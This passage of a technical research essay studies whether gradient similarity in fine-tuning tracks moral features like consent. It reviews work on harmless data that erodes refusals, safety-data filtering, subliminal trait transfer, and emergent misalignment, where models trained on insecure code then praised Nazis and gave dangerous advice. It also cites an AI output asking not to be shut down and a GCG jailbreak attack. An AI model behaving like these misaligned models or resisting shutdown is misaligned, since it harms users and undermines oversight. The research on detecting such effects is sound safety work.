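| Medical, consent | +0.87 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Banking, no consent | +0.26 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Banking, consent | +0.16 | −0.75 | 0 |

In the last column, the model separates medical cases perfectly but learns nothing about consent in banking, so testing only on medical cases would again miss the difference.

So whether contrasting data will transfer depends on the size of the cross-topic contrast relative to the within-topic contrast, not on which feature explains most of the similarity. The absolute size of the contrasts affects only how long the transfer takes and how many examples it needs. If both contrasts were 0.02, consent would explain even less of the matrix than in the original example, but the transfer ratio would be 1.

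### Contrasting examples in real fine-tuning

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in real models in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request began with the name Michael, and each answer was an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. When they then asked general questions, again with the name Michael, only 8.1% of the answers had a 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 bird requests from James or Alice, answered with current bird names, raised the figure to 71.9%. The figure stayed low for other names.

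The bird task corresponds to medicine in the example, the name Michael to the absence of consent, and the general questions to banking. In the original 600 examples, the task and the name always occurred together. Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model, in which regularization assigns most of the effect on old-fashioned answers to the task until contrasting examples show that the task alone doesn't produce them. In a related experiment, a model learned to answer in German when it saw the name Michael. Adding contrasting examples produced 72% German, while twenty times as much of the original data produced at most 4% and extra training steps on that data produced none. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own.

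This is evidence about behavior, since Clarke and colleagues did not measure gradient similarity. The feature that the model learned was a name, which shows a risk of training on contrasting data: the model can learn any difference between the two sides. If every medical case with consent mentions a signature, the model may learn to look for signatures rather than consent.

Contrasting examples don't always help this much. Lu and colleagues added harmless prompts that sounded harmful, paired with helpful answers, to their refusal training. The share of such prompts that Llama-3-8B answered rose from 79% to 84% on XSTest, the source of the added prompts, but stayed at 59% on the OR-Bench benchmark. Separating harmful prompts from those that only sounded harmful in the model's activations before refusal training raised these figures to 93% and 85%. A small eigenvalue for the contrast would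 explain why the added prompts did so little in a few epochs, but Lu and colleagues did not test this. In the example, separating the prompts first would correspond to lowering the 0.54 similarity, which reduces the spillover from one-sided training and makes the contrast faster to learn.

### Kernel-target alignment

The example has one average per cell, but a real matrix has a row for every situation, and its eigenvectors rarely match the labels exactly. Kernel-target alignment measures how well a set of labels fits the whole matrix. Let y be a column with +1 for each situation without consent and −1 for each one with it. Then

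A(K, y) = yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖_F)

where ‖K‖_F is the Frobenius norm of K. The product yᵀKy adds the similarity of every pair with the same label and subtracts the similarity of every pair with different labels. For the four-by-four table, the alignment is 0.53 for topic and 0.08 for consent.

These values depend on the common pattern, which is unrelated to either label. Centering removes it by subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean from every entry, then adding back the overall mean. After centering, the alignment is 0.99 for topic and 0.15 for consent. In *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) found that in a classification task on DNA splice sites, a kernel's accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with its centered alignment and −0.45 with its uncentered alignment.

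Lim and colleagues applied the uncentered version to image classifiers that learn shortcuts. In one dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can do well in training by using the background. The labels the network learned had higher alignment than the true labels on this dataset and on one of celebrity faces. This supports the idea that networks tend to learn labels with high alignment, though the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's test predictions. Topic could be a similar shortcut in the hospital's data.

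Alignment can't replace the cross-topic contrast. When the 0.16 drops to 0.10 and transfer vanishes, the centered alignment for consent falls only from 0.15 to 0.08. The remaining 0.08 comes entirely from pairs within a topic. Averaging the products yᵢyⱼK(i, j) over only pairs from different topics fixes this and gives exactly half the cross-topic contrast.

High alignment doesn't guarantee good generalization either. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 36 image classifiers and compared the labels with kernels built from each layer's activations. One network had an alignment of nearly 1 in its last two layers but a test accuracy of 75%, while the best network reached 95%. They also found that the gradient kernel's alignment rose during training, so a value measured at the starting checkpoint may underestimate the alignment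 later in a long run.

### Regress similarity on shared features

A real set has several topics, styles and moral features, and situations may also differ in length or share particular words. Regression can estimate the contribution of each. Every pair of situations is one observation, and the outcome is its similarity:

similarity = β₀ + β₁(same topic) + β₂(same consent) + β₃(same topic and same consent) + other terms

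In the example, β₀ is 0.10, β₁ is 0.44, β₂ is 0.06 and β₃ is 0.02. With the β₃ term in the model, β₂ is the cross-topic contrast and β₂ + β₃ is the within-topic contrast. Without that term, the coefficient on shared consent would average the two contrasts, giving about 0.07. When the 0.16 drops to 0.10, the coefficient would still be about 0.04, suggesting some transfer where there is none.

The other terms might include shared style, difference in length, the proportion of words in common, and whether the two situations have the same stakes. Two situations from different topics could still share a style, so pairs that differ in both topic and style give the cleanest estimate of the contrast, with each combination given its own term.

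### Tests for pairs that share situations

Forty situations make 780 pairs but far fewer than 780 independent observations, because each situation appears in 39 pairs. One unusual situation can therefore shift dozens of similarities. Ordinary standard errors don't account for this dependence and can be badly wrong. Dekker and Krause (2026, *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*) simulated count data on networks, which have the same structure, and found that a standard normal test rejected a true null hypothesis up to 96% of the time.

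Social scientists who study networks solve this with the quadratic assignment procedure, which *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) traces back to a 1967 test by Mantel. The procedure shuffles the labels of the situations, not the pairs, so each row moves together with its column. It recomputes the statistic after each shuffle, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the one from the unshuffled data.

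Shuffling consent labels across the whole set would break up the minimal pairs. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) handles this kind of structure by allowing only rearrangements that preserve the dependence between observations. For a crossed set, this leads to two tests.

- **Swap the labels within each minimal pair separately.** This tests whether consent has any effect on the gradients. Swapping every pair at once leaves the contrast unchanged, so four pairs allow only eight different arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/8. The four consent pairs given earlier could therefore never produce a significant result, and a test at the 5% level needs at least six.
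- **Swap all the labels in a topic together.** This tests whether the effect of consent points the same way across topics, which is the question for transfer. The same arithmetic applies to the number of topics, so this test also needs at least six. With only medicine and banking, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2.

The first test can give false positives when used to answer the second question. Suppose consent has a strong effect in each topic, but these effects point in unrelated directions, so any cross-topic contrast is due to chance. Swapping pairs one at a time breaks up the effect within each topic, which makes the shuffled contrasts too small, and the real one looks large by comparison. Swapping whole topics keeps those effects intact, but it assumes that, if consent has no general effect, each topic's effect is as likely to point one way as the opposite way.

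Correlated predictors cause another problem. If cases with the same consent status also share more words, shuffling the consent labels removes that correlation as well. Dekker and Krause examine double semi-partialling, which predicts shared consent from the other terms, then shuffles only what those terms can't explain. They also report a 2025 proof by Shi and Ding that, in linear regression with other predictors, shuffling reliably tests one coefficient only if the statistic is the coefficient divided by a suitable standard error. The raw coefficient is also reliable when the predictors are uncorrelated, which is another reason to build the crossed set carefully.

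The size of the contrast also needs an interval. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) compares similarity matrices from brain recordings. It draws whole experimental conditions at random with replacement and leaves out any entry that compares a condition with itself. Conclusions about new topics require drawing whole topics in the same way. Pairs from two copies of one topic must also be left out, since they would otherwise count as cross-topic pairs and inflate the contrast. The interval for the transfer ratio will be wide when the within-topic contrast is close to zero, because the ratio divides by it.

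### Look at the eigenvectors

The methods so far test features that the researcher has already labeled. The eigenvectors of the full similarity matrix can show what else the kernel groups together. Each eigenvector gives every situation a score, so the researcher can read the situations with the highest and lowest scores and look for what each group has in common.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025; published at ICML 2026) tests whether the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features that a trained network uses. It scores each match by the absolute cosine between the eigenvector and a list of the feature's values on the same inputs. To compare groups of eigenvectors and features, it adds up the squared cosines.

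The first tests used small networks trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 29. Researchers already know such networks solve the problem with sine and cosine waves. In a network with one hidden layer, the eigenvalues fell sharply after the first 56 eigenvectors and again after the next 56. The first group matched the waves for the separate input numbers, with an overlap of 27.54 out of a possible 28 for one of the inputs. The second group matched the waves for the sum, with an overlap of 26.53. Random vectors scored about 1.8. The first group was present before training, while the second group's match grew as the network learned to handle new inputs. A one-layer transformer gave similar results, with overlaps of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4 when Lin analyzed each layer separately.

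The most realistic test used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, on 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. The features were grammatical properties of the next word, such as being a noun or a past-tense verb. Lin took the top 25 eigenvectors at each layer, picked the best one for each feature on half of the passages and measured its AUC on the other half. Lin compared the results with those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the model's activations vary most. The kernel's eigenvectors did better on 13 of the 14 features, all except third person. Their AUC was 0.994 against 0.964 for nouns, and 0.803 against 0.752 for pronouns.

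These results show that a gradient kernel can reflect meaningful features of a trained model, so it is reasonable to look for consent there. But the grammar of the next word is closely tied to the model's output, and consent may not be. The evidence is also correlational, as Lin points out, because no experiment changed an eigenvector to see whether behavior changed. And a search limited to the largest eigenvalues could miss consent, which ranks only third in the example even though it transfers well.

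A consent eigenvector from the whole set doesn't prove transfer either. When the 0.16 drops to 0.10, the consent pattern still has an eigenvalue of 0.08, but so does the pattern with its signs reversed in one topic, and software may return any mixture of the two. Computing the eigenvectors on one topic and applying them to another is a better test. Lin gives a formula that scores a new input by summing its kernel values with the original inputs, weighted by the eigenvector. If the original medical cases are weighted +1 without consent and −1 with it, a new medical case without consent scores 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08, and a banking case without consent scores 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. Dividing the second score by the first gives the transfer ratio again.

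### Which results support which reading

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Cases that share only consent status are more similar than cases that share only topic | The moral reading in its strong form: even one-sided training transfers mainly by consent |
| Topic dominates, but the transfer ratio is close to 1 | A weaker moral reading: consent transfers if the training data contain both sides |
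| The within-topic contrast is clearly positive and the transfer ratio is close to 0 | The surface reading: the checkpoint separates consent in each topic, but in unrelated directions |
| Both contrasts are close to 0 | The surface reading: a fixed kernel can hardly learn consent from any amount of data |
| The transfer ratio is clearly negative | Neither reading as it stands: check for a cue word whose meaning reverses between topics |

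The example falls between the second and third rows, though closer to the second. Researchers should choose the boundaries before computing the kernel. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the ratio is zero, so if the boundary for the surface reading is 0.2, the whole interval should lie below 0.2 to support that reading. An interval from −0.3 to 0.9 supports neither reading, and researchers would need to test more topics.

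A high transfer ratio for consent also has to be compared with the ratios for the control pairs. If the ratio is 0.75 from medicine to banking and 0.70 from medicine to files that a website accepts or rejects, the kernel is mostly grouping obstacles in general.

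## What gradient similarity selects in ordinary training data

The largest gradient comparisons so far use ordinary fine-tuning datasets rather than crossed sets. Researchers score every example by how similar its gradient is to the gradients of unsafe answers, then look at which examples rank highest. These datasets have no labels for stakes, consent or power, so the rankings are only indirect evidence about moral features. They do show that format accounts for much of what a gradient score selects in unbalanced data.

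### Lists, bullet points and mathematics

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) searched harmless fine-tuning data for the examples that most weaken a chat model's refusals. It scored two public instruction datasets by gradient similarity to a few harmful answers, then fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on the 100 highest-ranked examples. The model then answered most of the harmful requests in a benchmark, compared with about one in eight after training on 100 random examples from the same dataset. The selected examples looked harmless and were disproportionately lists, bullet points and math problems.

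Similarity to harmful answers alone did not rank the data properly, since the lowest-ranked examples could do as much damage as the highest-ranked ones. The ranking improved when He and colleagues subtracted each example's similarity to refusals of the same requests. The one-step rule explains why this helps. Let g(z) be the loss gradient of a training example z, and let g_harm and g_safe be the average loss gradients of the harmful answers and the refusals. One training step on z then changes the average margin between answering and refusing by about

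η [g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe]

Apart from rescaling, the bracket is the score with refusals subtracted. The first term predicts only whether the harmful answer becomes more likely. But a training example could make the refusal more likely by the same amount, for instance by making fluent English more likely in general, and then the model's choice would not change.

Format caused at least some of the damage. When the researchers rewrote the answers in a random sample as lists, the rate of harmful answers after training roughly quadrupled. This is stronger evidence than a ranking because only the format changed, but it doesn't explain why lists matter. He et al. suggest that training on lists may shift the model's first words away from "I'm sorry" and toward something like "1.", which starts the task immediately.

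The reference answers also affected which formats ranked highest. When the reference answers were about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 examples from one dataset asked for a list. When they were hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were math or unit conversion problems. Instructions for a crime often come in steps, so the list requests may have ranked high partly because their answers had a similar format.

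Another weakness of the comparison with a random sample is that 100 random examples are more varied than 100 lists. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that examples from a single cluster of similar list questions weakened safety even more than examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones. Some of the damage may therefore come from training repeatedly in one direction, whether or not that direction is related to harm.

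### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues used gradient similarity to remove data rather than select it. They started with Tulu 3, a public collection of almost a million fine-tuning examples that includes chat, mathematics, code and safety data. Using SimpleLoRIF and a small Qwen model, they compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset. They removed the 20% most similar to those answers and called the rest SafeTulu.

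They fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and on versions of Tulu 3 with a different 20% removed, using three random seeds each time. The table shows how often the models then gave a harmful answer under GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimized string of characters to each harmful request. The content judge was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that rated each example's safety from its text.

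| Model | Nothing removed | Random 20% removed | Content judge | Score from He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model. It also did best against an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, though it improved on unfiltered training by only 3 to 7 points. Scores on knowledge, math and coding benchmarks mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. Examples identified with one small model's gradient score therefore mattered for other model families too, which suggests that the score measured a property of the data and not just a quirk of one checkpoint.

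The 20% budget understates how well the content judge can perform. On Llama 3.2 1B, the judge worked best when it removed 10% of examples, with an attack success rate of 35.0%. The gradient filter's best result, at 20%, was almost 5 points lower. But when both methods removed 5% or 10%, they differed by just over a point, which is within the noise. At 40%, the gradient filter's benefit disappeared and its attack success rate rose to 39.0%. Reddy and colleagues think each method eventually runs out of damaging examples and starts removing ones that support safety.

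SafeTulu's score does not subtract similarity to refusals, yet it surprisingly did better than the score that does. One possible reason is that it grouped the unsafe reference answers into clusters instead of averaging them all. Another is that it covered each whole response, whereas He and colleagues designed their score to use only the first ten tokens. The experiment did not test these two differences separately.

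### What the filter removed

The content judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three math subsets. The gradient filter removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4% of them, so the filter was responding to something the judge was not.

Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in what the filter removed from each subset. In the math subset with the lowest removal rate, the filter was 1.7 times as likely as usual to remove solutions in which Python code had crashed. In another subset, it was about 1.7 times as likely as usual to remove simple requests for a Python function, but only half as likely to remove calculus modeling problems. It also tended to remove narrative arithmetic, which carries quantities through a story without setting up equations. The researchers suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of immediate compliance.

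They also stress that these patterns are only suggestive, and the results support that caution. The filter removed solutions with crashed code at 1.7 times the usual rate of 7.9%, so it still kept about 86% of them. Some patterns went the other way in one coding subset, where the filter removed high-level discussions of software architecture more often than usual and answers with runnable code slightly less often. The filter also did not simply remove short answers, since removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 main subsets.

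Reddy and colleagues propose testing causation by removing only the solutions with crashed code, retraining, and checking whether attacks succeed less often. The control should be a run that removes the same number of random examples from the same subset.

The compliance explanation fits the results on Tulu 3's safety data least well. The filter removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, about twice its overall rate, and some of the WildJailbreak examples it removed were refusals. One was a single sentence declining an illegal request, while a refusal that the filter kept was longer and offered an alternative. A score that tracked only compliance should rank refusals near the bottom. A likely reason this one didn't is that the refused requests and the unsafe reference answers are both about harmful activities. The content judge, which reads only the text, removed similar shares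 of these two subsets.

### Similarity without shared meaning

Two texts can also be similar under the kernel because the same model wrote them. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, note that two responses from one model can be very similar even when their meanings are unrelated. They also suggest that fine-tuning can lead a model to answer one question with phrases or facts from the response to another. If one model wrote both the unsafe reference answers and part of the training data, a ranking might pick out that model's writing habits.

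Behavior can also pass from one model to another through such data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too, as long as it started from the same model as the teacher.

The linear approximation shows how this can happen. Let Δ be the teacher's parameters minus the student's. On a number prompt xᵢ, their outputs differ by about ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) · Δ. If the student takes one step toward the teacher's output under a squared loss, its output on an unrelated prompt x changes by

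η k(x, xᵢ) [∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) · Δ]

The same step moves the student's parameters along Δ by an amount proportional to [∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) · Δ]², which can't be negative. Each example therefore moves the student toward the teacher or leaves it where it is, whatever the example is about. The kernel value between a number prompt and a question about owls may be tiny and have either sign, but the teacher's outputs differ from the student's in a correlated way, so thousands of small effects can add up. A filter that checks only for individual examples with high similarity could therefore miss a dataset's combined effect, although the argument doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

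Some older evidence suggests that larger models depend less on wording. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) searched for the pretraining text that most affected particular outputs in models with up to 52 billion parameters. The top-ranked passages often just shared words with the output in smaller models, but more often shared its themes in the largest. For example, when the output was an AI asking not to be shut down, the passages included themes of survival. But a passage's influence could almost vanish if its key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

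Later work doesn't show gradient similarity steadily tracking meaning more closely. Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that it tracks answer format much more than task. In a test by Reddy and colleagues on insecure code, the gradient signal strengthened up to 14 billion parameters but was weaker at 32 billion.

### Style or a readiness to comply

The rankings have two main interpretations. On the style interpretation, the kernel groups lists with lists and short answers with short answers. On the disposition interpretation, it tracks a tendency, such as starting on any task immediately, and certain styles rank highly because they usually accompany it. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example of how this could happen with tone. It argues that training a model to be warm weakens safety because warmth and compliance occur together in the data, not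 because of empathy itself.

The best evidence for the style interpretation comes from an experiment that varied the style of both the training data and the test requests. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, with separate versions that asked for lists or poems. They then gave each trained model the same harmful requests in several styles. Attack success rose sharply when the request matched the style of the training data, whereas a general increase in compliance would have affected all styles about equally. Adding a few safety examples in the same style as the training data largely prevented the increase.

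Hsiung and colleagues found a related but weaker effect when they varied the safety data. They safety-trained Llama-2 models on examples chosen either at random or because their hidden states were most or least similar to those of data from a later fine-tuning task. With 5,000 safety examples and later training on dialogue summaries, the 13-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 80% of test requests when the safety examples were the most similar and 70% when they were the least similar. Some of that gap may have existed before the later training, when the average rates were already 17% and 10%. When the later data came from a general instruction dataset, random safety examples sometimes gave the worst result. The study also compared hidden states rather than gradients, so it supports only a loose link between similarity and lost safety.

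Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the disposition interpretation in *DataShield*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data and found that its activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. But on harmful requests, the activations had moved along a direction that distinguishes compliant answers from refusals. The model could apparently still detect harmful requests but had become more disposed to comply with them.

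The researchers then scored training examples by how far they would move a model in that direction. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the highest-scoring 20% of a harmless dataset cut attack success after training from 61.8% to 32.5%. Using He and colleagues' gradient score to choose the 20% cut it only to 52.0%. So a score built to measure compliance identified the damaging examples better than gradient similarity to harmful answers did.

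These studies also disagree about which styles are risky. The examples that Zhang and colleagues scored as riskiest tended to be long answers to open-ended questions, while SafeTulu's filter often removed short, direct tasks. Math ranked high in risk for He and colleagues, but one of Tulu 3's math subsets had the lowest removal rate in the collection. If a style were dangerous in itself, the studies would probably agree more, although differences in datasets, models and scores could also explain the disagreement.

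A mixed explanation fits this evidence best. Fine-tuning seems to make models more ready to comply, but it can tie that readiness to the style of the examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. It found that when models learned to answer harmless requests they had previously refused, the change carried over strongly to harmful requests only when no surface cue could explain the change.

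Neither interpretation means that the kernel tracks consent. Handing over a record immediately is right if the patient has agreed and wrong if they have refused, but a kernel that tracked only readiness to comply would treat the two cases alike.

### An experiment to separate them

In reference answers like those in the ranking studies, the harmful answer is often a series of steps, while the refusal is usually a sentence or two of prose. Subtracting the similarity to one from the similarity to the other can therefore leave a difference in format as well as compliance. A better experiment would give both reference answers the same format.

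Researchers could start with harmless requests and write four sets of training answers. In two sets, the answers would do the task immediately, one set using lists and the other prose. In the other two, they would first ask for a missing detail, with the same split between lists and prose. A single model should write all four sets, with answers of matched length. The test requests would be ones the assistant should decline, such as requests for someone's records without their consent. Each would have a compliant reply and a refusal, either both as lists or both in prose. Researchers would then use the kernel to predict how each training set changes the model's margin for the compliant reply over the refusal.

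| Training answers | If only style matters | If general compliance matters | If compliance is tied to style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that do the task | Little change | Rises in both formats | Rises mainly for lists |
| Prose that does the task | Little change | Rises in both formats | Rises mainly for prose |
| Lists that ask first | Little change | Falls in both formats | Falls mainly for lists |
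| Prose that asks first | Little change | Falls in both formats | Falls mainly for prose |

The predicted changes in the first column are small because the two replies being compared have the same style, so the effect of style cancels out. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each set would show whether behavior follows the same pattern as the kernel's predictions.

Adding a version of each test request in which the person has consented would help test whether the kernel tracks consent, the moral feature. If the kernel tracks only readiness to comply, training on answers that do the task immediately should raise the margin equally with and without consent. A smaller rise without consent, repeated across topics, would suggest that the kernel also tracks consent.

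## What gradients show when harmful and harmless examples are matched

The instruction datasets in the ranking studies were not balanced, so differences in format could be mistaken for differences in harm. Research on emergent misalignment offers a better comparison, with two datasets that contain the same code but differ in why the user wants it.

### Insecure code and its classroom twin

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the phenomenon in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment*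 (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley and colleagues also made two control datasets. One has the same coding tasks with secure answers. The other, the educational version, keeps the insecure answers but changes the requests so that the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control made models broadly misaligned. The researchers suggest that an assistant who hides flaws in someone's program seems to have bad intentions, while one who gives a teacher the vulnerable code they asked for need not.

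The insecure and educational versions are close to the minimal pairs needed to test the kernel. They share the same topic and answers, so a kernel that tracked only those would not distinguish them. The test questions are about other subjects, such as making money or a failing marriage, so a difference between the versions will show up only if it generalizes across topics.

The requests differ in wording, though, and later work shows that this affects how the trained model behaves. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational version. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were wrapped in classroom language with a note about legitimate purposes. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. The effect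 was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

So the educational version can also teach harmful behavior, but tie it to classroom wording. In any gradient comparison, test questions that don't mention a class will resemble the plain requests in the insecure version more than the teacher's requests in the educational version. The educational version could then show a smaller effect because of this difference in wording, rather than the difference in intent.

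### The first step of training

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf compared the two versions at the starting checkpoint of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf computed the direction of Adam's first step, which depends only on the signs of the combined gradient, from 64 examples of each dataset D:

u_D = −sign(∇L_D(θ₀))

where L_D is the loss on the answers. The push on test question i is then

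∇fᵢ(θ₀) · u_D

where fᵢ is the behavior margin between a misaligned answer and an aligned answer to the same question. A positive push means that the first step favors the misaligned answer. This is the sign-based kernel in the form recommended earlier for forecasts.

Both answers in each pair came from the same three models, which earlier researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, the margin could have reflected a difference in writing style. The set had 195 pairs of answers to 75 questions, and Nadaf averaged the pairs for each question before running any tests.

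Insecure code pushed harder toward misaligned answers than the educational version did on 52 of the 75 questions (69%). When Nadaf randomly flipped the signs of the differences, almost no arrangement gave an average as large as the real one (p of about 0.0001). But the difference was small. Measured as a cosine, the push averaged 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0178 for the educational version, so only about 7% of the effect of insecure code depended on the framing. The pushes from the two versions also had a correlation of 0.99 across questions.

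| First step on | Average cosine with the gradient of the margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with answers shuffled between tasks | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Secure code | 0.0182 |
| Insecure code for teaching | 0.0178 |
| A random direction | 0.000003 |

The three matched code datasets come out in a sensible order. Insecure code pushed harder toward misaligned answers than secure code on 84% of the questions, while the educational version did not differ reliably from secure code. The other results make no moral sense. Ordinary chat, which is harmless and helpful, pushed harder than insecure code. Shuffled code, which pairs tasks with the wrong answers, pushed hardest of all, though it's hard to see why a mismatched answer would be more malicious than a hidden security flaw.

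Ranking these datasets by raw similarity to misalignment would therefore lead to removing the chat before the insecure code. Nearly any text produces the large shared push, which is like the common part of the toy model. The moral difference appears only after subtracting one matched dataset from another.

Nadaf does not establish where the shared push comes from. Answer length may explain part of it. The strongest misaligned answers tended to be long, so Nadaf had to accept pairs that differed by up to 96 tokens. The margin sums log-probabilities over all of an answer's tokens, so if the misaligned answers are still longer on average, any training that makes ordinary prose more likely will raise it. That would fit the high value for chat, though not obviously the one for shuffled code. Dividing each answer's total log-probability by its token count would test this.

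### Which questions showed the difference

The 75 questions are not all independent. In Nadaf's breakdown by category, 32 of them are the eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues or paraphrases of those eight. Insecure code pushed harder than the educational version on 28 of those 32 questions, but on only 24 of the other 43, which is close to chance. The average difference was also about four times as large on the 32 as on the other 43.

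Nadaf's test counts every paraphrase as a separate question. Averaging each of the eight questions with its paraphrases leaves 51 questions, and insecure code has the larger push on 30 of them (59%). The average difference falls by about two fifths. It may well still be greater than zero, but the evidence for that is weaker than the original p-value implies, and much of it comes from questions on which insecure code was already known to cause trouble.

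A second experiment tested whether the difference comes from the meaning of the framing or just from the extra words in the request. Nadaf put text before harmful training examples that made the bad behavior unsurprising, so that the behavior would reveal less about the speaker. Compared with a scrambled text of the same length, this framing reduced the push toward misaligned answers by slightly more than the whole gap between insecure and educational code. The scrambled text had only about a tenth of the effect. So coherent framing changes the gradient, and extra length can't explain the result. A coherent text about something irrelevant would be a stricter control, since scrambling destroys every kind of meaning.

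The labels "harmful" and "harmless" also fit this model less well than they fit GPT-4o. After Nadaf fine-tuned it on each version, the educational models gave misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure ones. The first-step result therefore shows that the gradient changes with the framing, but it can't show that this change tracks which dataset is more dangerous.

### Scoring the examples one at a time

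Reddy and colleagues used the insecure dataset and the secure control, which are matched less closely because the tasks are the same but the code in the answers differs. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models fine-tuned on insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and used Claude 5 Opus to keep only the clearly misaligned ones. They then used SimpleLoRIF to score each of the 12,000 code examples by the average similarity of its gradient to the gradients of those answers. The AUC is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one.

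They computed the scores once with the original instruction-tuned model and once with the model fine-tuned on insecure code. They also swapped the harmful answers between the two models.

| Model computing the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
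| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and broad harm appears in the gradients only after the model has become misaligned. The kernel account requires similarity at the starting checkpoint, so the results from before fine-tuning matter more here, and they offer little support for that account.

With 6,000 examples on each side, the standard error of an AUC near chance is about 0.005, so 0.552 and 0.431 both differ clearly from 0.5, in opposite directions. Mistral's 0.431 means that secure code was slightly closer to the harmful answers. But this standard error treats the small set of harmful answers as fixed. Replacing Mistral's own answers with Qwen's raised the AUC from 0.431 to 0.502, so the choice of answers shifts the AUC by more than most of these values differ from 0.5.

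In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models not trained on insecure code, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. This is some evidence that larger models separate the two kinds of code better, but a range of 0.08 is hard to interpret when changing the harmful answers can move the AUC by almost as much.

Swapping in Mistral's harmful answers reversed the result for the fine-tuned Qwen model. The AUC was 0.247, so the secure example scored higher in about three quarters of comparisons. This separation is stronger than the one with Qwen's own answers (AUC 0.604), and in the opposite direction. If the fine-tuned Qwen model's gradients grouped harmful text by its harmfulness, both sets of answers should have been closer to the insecure code. The fine-tuned Mistral model does show this pattern with both sets.

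### Training on only one side

The results after fine-tuning are confounded because the models had trained on the insecure examples and never on the secure ones. A loss gradient points toward what the model has not yet learned, so the gradient for a secure example may point back toward the original model and undo some of the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also produced the harmful answers, so undoing it would make them less likely. Secure code would then score low because training on it would reverse the fine-tuning, whatever the fine-tuning was about. A model fine-tuned on tab-indented code might show a similar link between that code and anything else the fine-tuning had changed.

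Reddy and colleagues' comparison with the original models does not separate misalignment from familiarity with the insecure examples. Fine-tuning produced both, so either could raise the AUC. Using insecure examples held out of training would have helped, as would comparing with a model fine-tuned on equal amounts of secure and insecure code.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on half good and half bad advice, so both halves were equally familiar. They scored the examples against the model's answers to 44 general questions, counting misaligned and aligned answers with opposite signs. The score, which included a curvature correction, separated bad advice from good with an AUC of 0.917. Gradients in a fine-tuned model can therefore separate harmful from harmless examples even when both are equally familiar.

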